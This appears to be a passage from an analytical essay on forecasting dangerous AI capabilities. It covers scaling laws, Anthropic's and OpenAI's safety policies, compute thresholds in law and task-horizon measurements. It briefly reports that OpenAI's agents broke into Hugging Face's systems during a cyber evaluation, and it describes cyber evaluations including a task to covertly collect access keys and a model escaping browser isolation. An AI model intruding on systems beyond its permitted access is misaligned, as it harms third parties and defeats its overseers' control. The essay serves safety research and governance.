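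The neural predictor starts from results in the first fifth of the same training run, so the comparison doesn't show that it can forecast a model nobody has begun to train. Hu and colleagues also tested only classification tasks, and their largest test model had just 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, where models this small often score near chance, the logistic method's average error was 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 from predicting the same average score every time. The neural predictor's error was 2.0, but a small error is easy to achieve when scores hardly move. A harder test would be to predict performance on a task where scores stay at chance throughout the first fifth of training and rise later, especially if that pattern resembles nothing in the earlier runs.

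## Loss and training compute as warning signs for dangerous capabilities

A developer who can't forecast a model's score on a particular task might still avoid unpleasant surprises by scaling up gradually and testing along the way. Loss or training compute would then serve as a gauge that shows when the next test is due. The case for relying on such a gauge has four steps:

1. A developer can forecast a model's loss from its training compute.
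2. The loss fixes the model's average ability across many tasks.
3. Dangerous abilities rise with average ability.
4. If the developer raises compute in small steps, each step therefore adds only a little danger, which leaves time to test the model and prepare safeguards before the next step.

Loss forecasts work well over small increases in compute, such as from one model to another with four times as much. Loss also predicts average ability fairly reliably among models trained on the same text, but less reliably when developers change the text or the training method.

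The link between average ability and dangerous ability is much less secure. A skill that matters for one token in a million hardly affects the aggregate loss, so it can appear early, late or suddenly without a visible change in the loss trend. Ganguli and colleagues describe Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters all scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may appear in the same way.

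Even if dangerous ability rises with average ability, a small drop in loss can accompany a large rise in ability. Under the compute equation of Kaplan and colleagues, quadrupling the compute lowers the loss by about 7% (4^(−0.050) ≈ 0.93). Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, it would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only 0.034 nats, or less than 2%. All versions of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, so the 175-billion-parameter version used about 13 times the compute of the 13-billion one. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between those two versions, which were slightly less than two fourfold steps apart in compute. A developer who tested after every fourfold step would have tested one model in between and would probably have caught the ability while it was still rising. The warning would have come from the addition test, because the loss showed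 nothing unusual.

### Effective compute and the fourfold rule

Better training methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so raw compute understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in technique. The company planned to track it through measures of capability, such as cross-entropy loss on a test set.

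Suppose a company's old method follows Kaplan and colleagues' equation, with a loss of 2.37 nats at 10 petaflop-days and 2.21 at 40. If a new method reaches 2.21 nats with only 20 petaflop-days, the new model has an effective compute of 40 petaflop-days. Actual compute has doubled since the 10-petaflop-day model, but effective compute has grown fourfold.

Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the warning level is 10 units and the danger level is 60, then in the worst case one test just below 10 finds nothing and the next comes just below 40. Effective compute can still grow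 by a factor of 1.5 before reaching 60, so training can continue during the tests. If the tests gave a warning and the necessary safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

One set of tests covered the ability to act autonomously. In one task, the model had to build a working copy of Anthropic's service that secretly collected customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. If the tries are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success per try passes a task about 65% of the time, so the warning could come well before a model became reliable.

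However, setting a sixfold buffer requires predicting how a model's dangerous abilities will change when its effective compute grows sixfold, which is the kind of forecast that frequent testing was supposed to make unnecessary. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

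The policy changed as follows:

| Version | When full testing or reporting is due | How the policy measures effective compute | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | By capabilities, such as loss on a test set | Sixfold |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | After a fourfold increase on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods | By performance on relevant tasks | No fixed size |
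| 3.0 (from February 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months | Not used | No fixed size |

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic moved away from loss on general text. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers in question. Version 2.2 (2025) has the same wording, and both versions describe the measurement as an open research question.

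Measuring loss on relevant text reduces the dilution of rare skills but doesn't remove it. A cyberattack skill that matters for one token in 10,000 of computer code, and lowers the loss on each of those tokens by one nat, would lower the average loss on code by only 0.0001 nats.

Errors in the loss also produce large errors in estimates of effective compute. A company that measures its own models consistently could have smaller errors than the published Chinchilla fits. But if it relied on loss alone, an error as large as the one in those fits could make a twofold increase in effective compute look like a fourfold one, or hide most of a real fourfold increase.

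Anthropic tracked fine-tuning improvements by elapsed time because it had no metric for their effect. Six months therefore count the same whether they bring a minor adjustment or an entirely new training method.

### What replaced the fourfold rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions effective compute only in its list of past changes. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they could cause catastrophic harm and how well its safeguards work. If the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also explain how that model changes the analysis. The policy does not define "significantly" by a multiple of compute. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has the same main sections.

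Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the rewrite, one of which concerns the idea that small steps leave time to test. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The other reasons have little to do with measurement. Governments had acted slowly, and Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful companies paused while others went ahead.

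The new version also ties warnings less closely to a response. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The 2026 policy requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, though the company may still pause at other times.

Reporting on a fixed schedule requires no assumption about how loss relates to danger. But the interval stays the same when progress speeds up, so more than one fourfold step could occur between reports.

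### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used raw compute, which is easier to define than effective compute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

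The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

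The Act's preamble justifies the rule by describing training compute as one relevant approximation of capability. It also notes that developers allocate compute in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) add that compute is easy to quantify and that outsiders can check it. They recommend using compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, but advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

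The loss law supports part of this reasoning, since compute predicts average loss well within a family of models. But a power law has no special scale, so it gives no reason to think that danger begins at 10²⁵ operations. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, the model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.920 nats. Training it on half as much text would put it well below the threshold but raise its loss only to about 1.928. The threshold makes more sense as a rough marker of which models were the most advanced when legislators chose it.

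A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the compute. Conversely, as computing becomes cheaper, the threshold also covers more ordinary models.

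In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects more broadly that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones, and to methods that improve a model after its main training run. The EU rule does count compute used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data before release, but not compute used when users run the model.

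California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, also sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting later training closes one loophole, but the law still counts an operation used to predict web pages the same as one used to practise cyberattacks, which is hard to defend if the concern is a specific ability.

These objections count strongly against using compute to measure danger, but less against using it as a filter to choose which models to test. A filter can be useful if it selects most of the models worth testing, even if many that it selects turn out to be harmless. It fails if a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold and nothing else leads anyone to test it.

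### From loss to indistinguishable text

To give the loss a practical meaning, Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" (2023) converts the loss above the irreducible level into the amount of text someone would need to tell a model's writing from a person's.

Imagine a judge who knows the exact probability that the model gives to each possible next token, and also the true probability that a human writer would produce it. The judge reads a passage by a person and updates the odds after each token. If the true probability of a token is 0.4 and the model gives it 0.2, for example, the odds that a person wrote the passage double. The logarithm of the odds rises on average by *L* − *E* per token, the model's loss above the floor. Starting from even odds, reaching odds of *K* to 1 therefore takes about

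*n* = ln *K* / (*L* − *E*)

tokens. If the model's loss is 0.05 nats above the floor, odds of 100 to 1 take 4.6/0.05, or about 92 tokens. By the refitted constants, Chinchilla is 0.157 nats above the floor, and the judge would need only about 29 tokens.

People are worse judges than this ideal one, so Epoch AI multiplies the length by an estimated factor. It then considers a demanding intellectual task, such as writing a scientific paper. If nobody could tell a model's papers from a scientist's, even after reading them in full, the model should be able to do the work that goes into them. The compute needed to reach such a low loss would then be an upper limit on the compute needed to automate that work. Less compute might be enough, because a model could write good papers in a style that gives it away immediately.

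The argument assumes that the scaling law continues to much larger models, that researchers know the irreducible loss, and that an average over all text applies to the text that matters. The numbers are very sensitive to the first two assumptions. Scaling up from Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter to within 0.05 nats of the irreducible loss would take about 600 times Chinchilla's compute by the refitted constants, but about 22,000 times by the original ones.

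For even an ideal judge to need all of a 10,000-token paper to reach odds of 100 to 1, the loss would have to come within 0.00046 nats of the floor. With the refitted constants, this takes more than 10¹⁴ times Chinchilla's compute. If a human judge needs ten times as much text as the ideal one, the figure falls by a factor of about 400,000, to about 4 × 10⁸. No experiment comes close to testing the law over such a large range of compute, so these results are more useful for showing what the method depends on than for setting a date or a budget.

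The formula also covers only the case where the judge reads human text, because the loss measures how well a model predicts human text. If the judge reads the model's own text, evidence accumulates at a different rate, which the loss doesn't determine. A model can predict human text well on average and still occasionally write something no person would, and it then has to continue from its own mistake.

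The averaging assumption is the most serious weakness for dangerous capabilities. A passage of 92 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance of including a skill that matters for one token in a million. A model could therefore pass as human for a long time without having the skill. It could also have the skill and still be easy to recognize as a machine by its tone, as many chatbots are. The Direct Approach may give a rough idea of how far a model is from imitating people in general, but it offers little warning about a particular kind of attack.

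### Training that doesn't lower the loss

Since about 2024, developers have gotten many of their improvements from training that doesn't aim to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. This process doesn't reward better predictions of ordinary web pages, so the loss on those pages can stay the same or even rise while the model becomes much better at solving problems.

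The Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its pretraining loss was already fixed when reinforcement learning began, so it could not reflect this gain.

Reinforcement learning has regularities of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, where a GPU-hour is one hour of use of a single AI chip. They tracked the share of problems that a model solved on a set held back from training. This pass rate, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve in the compute, *C*, spent on reinforcement learning:

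*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *R*₀ is 20%, *A* is 60%, *B* is 1 and *C*ₘ is 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 28% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 52% after 40,000 and just under 58% after 160,000. The first two fourfold increases add 12 percentage points each, and the third adds less than 6. A power law in the loss has no such limit apart from the irreducible loss.

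Khatri and colleagues used the early part of one long reinforcement learning run to predict its later results, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, with good accuracy. So improvement from reinforcement learning can be forecast in some cases, though not from the pretraining loss. They also found that training recipes differ in the performance they can eventually reach, while many smaller choices mainly affect how quickly a model gets there. A curve fitted to one recipe may therefore badly underestimate a better one. Their main results concern mathematics problems similar to those used in training, so they don't show that a dangerous ability would improve as smoothly.

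In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)*, Epoch AI (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It attributes GPT-5's better performance to greater effort on reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. OpenAI doesn't publish the compute figures, but if the estimates are right, ranking the two models' capabilities by total training compute would put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expected the decline in compute to be temporary.

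Pretraining still limits what later training can achieve, and the limit seems firmer for some abilities than for others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of finished models exceed at a given pretraining compute. This upper boundary followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

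Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve without more pretraining compute. They also found that, before any post-training, models were already close to the curve on a test that relies heavily on factual knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

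There is decent evidence that pretraining compute is a better gauge of abilities that depend on knowledge than of those that depend on multi-step reasoning. Averaged over the benchmarks, the S-shaped curve had a calibration error of 2.2 percentage points on newer models, compared with 3.6 for a fixed boundary that ignored compute. These checks stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so they don't show that the curves extend to larger models. The 2% of models above the boundary may also be the ones that matter most for assessing danger.

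A model can also become more capable after training by spending more compute on each problem. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, find a mistake and try a different approach. Its parameters and its loss on any given text stay the same. Making several attempts has a similar effect if someone can recognize a success. An attacker, for example, can often test an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, by running it.

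The result of a safety test therefore depends on the budget as well as the model. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing for each attempt at its 2023 tasks, which it considered equal to eight hours of an expert's work. It also required protections for a model that could become dangerous through further training at less than 1% of the original run's cost. By the refitted constants, using 1% more compute for pretraining would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by less than 0.0003 nats. The same compute could have a much greater effect on what the model can do if the developer used it for reinforcement learning.

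### How OpenAI judged Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports this designation with benchmark results and expert assessments, and cites no figure for loss or training compute.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model is Critical if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and developing working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets, given only a general description of the goal. Because both criteria concern what a model can do, a loss figure could at most have prompted OpenAI to test for these abilities.

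Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because some of these flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. All 20 were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and exploited two V8 flaws that nobody had reported.

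Experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections. In the browser, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let it escape the browser's isolation and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain complete control. Astra had access to its advanced cyber features in the tests behind OpenAI's published charts, so those results show what the model can do, not what the standard public version allows.

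A working exploit for an unknown flaw is much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than any loss could be, because it demonstrates the ability directly. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and its examples involve one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, whereas the first condition refers to many systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation, which may have included more than it published.

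OpenAI's public warning about Astra followed tests of a model that already existed, though the company may have tracked the model's loss and forecast some of its abilities internally. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and evaluations carried out over the previous few days. The firm designation followed on 1 September, and *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

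In this case, OpenAI made time to respond by delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The larger runs it held back for longer were reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, and pretraining loss would not reflect that kind of training.

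## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from test results

OpenAI's tests of Astra measured what a finished model could do. Forecasters can predict a later model's abilities by extrapolating earlier models' test results instead of their loss. Unlike the pretraining loss, test results reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, and outsiders can measure them even when a company publishes neither its loss nor its compute. But it is hard to find results that change regularly enough to extrapolate and also bear on a particular danger.

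### A few ability scores in place of many

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Each model's scores make it a point in an eight-dimensional space. The first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first component is roughly a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

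Within a family of models, the component scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute *C*. If *S* stands for a model's component scores and *f* for its family,

*S* ≈ *θ*_f log *C* + *ν*_f

The constants *θ*_f and *ν*_f describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. The component scores then predict the score *y* on some other task:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) ≈ *β* · *S* + *α*

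This is an S-shaped curve. With one component, *β* = 2 and *α* = −3, a model with *S* = 1 scores 27% and a model with *S* = 2 scores 73%.

Only the first equation includes the model family. The second therefore implies that once the component scores are known, knowing the family or the compute doesn't improve the prediction. *S* is more like temperature than model size or data is, because it describes the trained network rather than the settings of the training run. But it still summarizes only outward behaviour, so it wouldn't satisfy Krakauer and colleagues.

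Ruan and colleagues tested the idea by fitting the curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone, often even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The curves predicted the newer models' results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data.

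They also used only weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that takes many actions in a row to complete a task. This result is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, but they tested the predictions on only the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

Reducing eight benchmarks to three components is also a modest compression, and the components depend on which benchmarks are included. If none of the eight tests biology, the components can reflect skill in biology only as far as it correlates with the skills that are tested. A model specially trained in virology could then have the same component scores as one without that training.

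Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single number for its overall ability. It assumes that a model of ability *A* gets an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *d*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, where *s* sets how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this formula to a large table of results estimates *A*, *d* and *s* together for all the models and benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests, so the index can keep tracking progress after the best models reach full marks on the older benchmarks. But models with equal index values can have quite different strengths, so the index, like aggregate loss, can hide differences in the one ability someone is worried about.

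Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the best scores attainable at a given pretraining compute, also looked for principal components in their much larger collection of models. The first three again accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues had found that the lower components generally rose too. Both findings can be right, because Ruan and colleagues compared pretrained models within a single family, while Zhang and colleagues studied models that many developers had trained further in different ways. If an ability depends mostly on one of the lower components, compute will predict it poorly.

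The ability of models of a fixed size can also change greatly over time. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of models with 13 billion parameters would exceed. On difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. On a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who assumed in the early period that 13-billion-parameter models were harmless because they couldn't do hard mathematics would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method would reveal a new kind of training recipe, because more of the later models than expected would score above the curve. This warning is useful, but it comes only after the models exist.

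### Forecasting agents for 2026

Forecasting for a future date also requires predicting how the ability scores themselves will change. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to do this. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, from either training compute or a model's release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability, which was either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

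They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by repeatedly fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

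The release date gave better forecasts than compute with either intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. But some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors may be larger for forecasts a year or more ahead.

They then forecast how agents would score in January 2026, using the Elo rating because it was available for nearly all leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix, they forecast 54% for an agent with simple software tools and 87% for one with the best available set-up. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

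In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the higher forecast. That is a smaller miss than the typical error of 9.5 points in the earlier tests. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, below the forecast of 87%, unless its solutions happened to pass the faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. The close match between forecast and result is therefore weak evidence that the method predicted real programming ability.

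The 33-point gap between the two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified is also much larger than the method's typical error. It comes from elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best performance out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. Anyone forecasting a danger needs to know what a determined user could achieve, which can be far more than a standard test shows.

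Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. They expected agents to reach the expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a wide 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The length of a cyber task

General ability scores don't show how fast a particular dangerous ability is improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this directly for cyberattack skills by estimating the longest task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need.

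The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. Researchers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time an expert needs, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

The constant *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *s* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success, which is one hour if *s* is 1 and *h* is four hours.

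AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, applies this to self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

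The two estimates differ enough to matter for planning. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Three more months of evidence would have brought the forecast date forward by 16 months. Even the revised date would be too late if the two newest models are the start of a faster trend, which AISI considers unclear.

### Whether a trend over time is a law

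An exponential trend in the cyber horizon *H* has the form *H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *t* is now the calendar date and *T* the doubling time. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, like the loss law, and uses even fewer variables. It is also fairly robust, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks.

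The resemblance to the loss law is superficial, however. Developers can choose model size and data, so anyone with enough compute can test the loss law by training another model. The trend over time can't be tested this way because nobody can set the date in an experiment. Later models are more capable because their developers had more compute, better methods or more money, not because of the date itself. If companies halved their investment, the loss law would still predict the loss of each model they trained, but the trend over time would probably slow down.

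The exponential trend might still follow from a power law in effective compute. If the horizon grows as a power γ of effective compute, and effective compute doubles every τ months, then the horizon doubles every τ/γ months. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, and Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halves about every eight months. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute doubles every 4.2 months. Horizon doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months would then correspond to γ values of about 0.5 and 0.9.

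A change in the trend could therefore mean that γ or τ has changed, or that reinforcement learning has added something this calculation leaves out. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the dates alone, but they could by training models of several sizes with the same method and measuring their horizons. If γ proved constant, it would be much more like the exponents in the loss law.

The trend is more like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law was useful for decades, but it described an industry's progress rather than a property of silicon. AISI likewise describes its own curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

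### Running out of difficult tasks

A time horizon is hard to measure once a model completes nearly every task. Only six of the tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model could process. If a model could do 80% of all tasks of this length, it would still have about a one in four chance of completing six chosen at random (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The results therefore put a lower limit on ability but give little idea of how far the models exceed it.

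The limit was 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps it partly because models succeed so often without it that no horizon can be calculated. The limit makes different models comparable, but the results understate what they can do. In two larger exercises, where a model attacks a simulated company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both exercises, including one that no model had finished before. The networks were small and had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected organisation.

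METR has the same problem with its software tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. METR (2026) had already expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Long tasks are hard to add because each one requires experts willing to spend days on it.

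Even a horizon within the measurable range is uncertain. The human times are rough, and METR (2026) estimates that this could inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, with a possible range from no change to 60%. METR expects the bias mainly in the most capable models, which would make progress look faster than it is. A bias that affected all models equally would matter less for the doubling time.

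A horizon also applies to only one kind of task. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. We therefore can't use a trend measured on software to predict when a model will be able to help with biological weapons. To get a trend to extrapolate, researchers would have to build suitable tasks, time experts on them and test several generations of models.

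### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

Extrapolating from test scores fails when every existing model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution. Fine-tuning small models on examples of a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples made it appear in even weaker models.

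They describe the score as flat down to some pretraining loss *E* and rising in a straight line below it:

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

*B* is the score from guessing, *L* is the model's loss and *A* is the slope. The turning point *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(ln *D*)^α + *C*

After fitting these constants to fine-tuned models, they set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning. For example, if *k* is 0.1, α is 1 and *C* is 1.7, the ability appears at a loss of 2.55 nats after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.32 after 500, and at 1.86 with five examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning models with losses between 2.2 and 2.6 could therefore be enough to predict the turning point at 1.86, which none of them has reached.

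Snell and colleagues tested this on the public OpenLLaMA models. They made forecasts from training snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored at or near chance on four tests, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. They then left out the later snapshots to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, it succeeded using snapshots trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for the GSM8K math problems, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

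A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous, since by the refitted Chinchilla constants, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats. A forecast could therefore be off by the equivalent of more than a doubling in model size and still count as a success. Many of the forecasts were much closer, but the factor of four is better read as the best result so far than as a dependable margin. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score extrapolated a thousandfold, but it covered only problems that small models could already solve sometimes.

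The forecasts also assume that loss determines ability, at least for models trained on the same text. Snell and colleagues compared two generations of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. At the same loss on a common sample of web pages, the second generation was ahead on two of the tests. The method correctly predicted that it would be ahead on MMLU, but only because they fitted the method to each generation separately.

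For a harder example, they used APPS, a set of programming problems on which all the Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. They forecast that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has checked this forecast, because Meta's largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

Applying the method to a dangerous capability requires training a model on worked examples of it. Exploiting known software flaws might be suitable, because solutions exist and a computer can check them. Planning a long attack on a company is much less suitable. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method is also risky, because a successful experiment produces a small model with some of the dangerous capability.

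### Estimating rare harmful outputs

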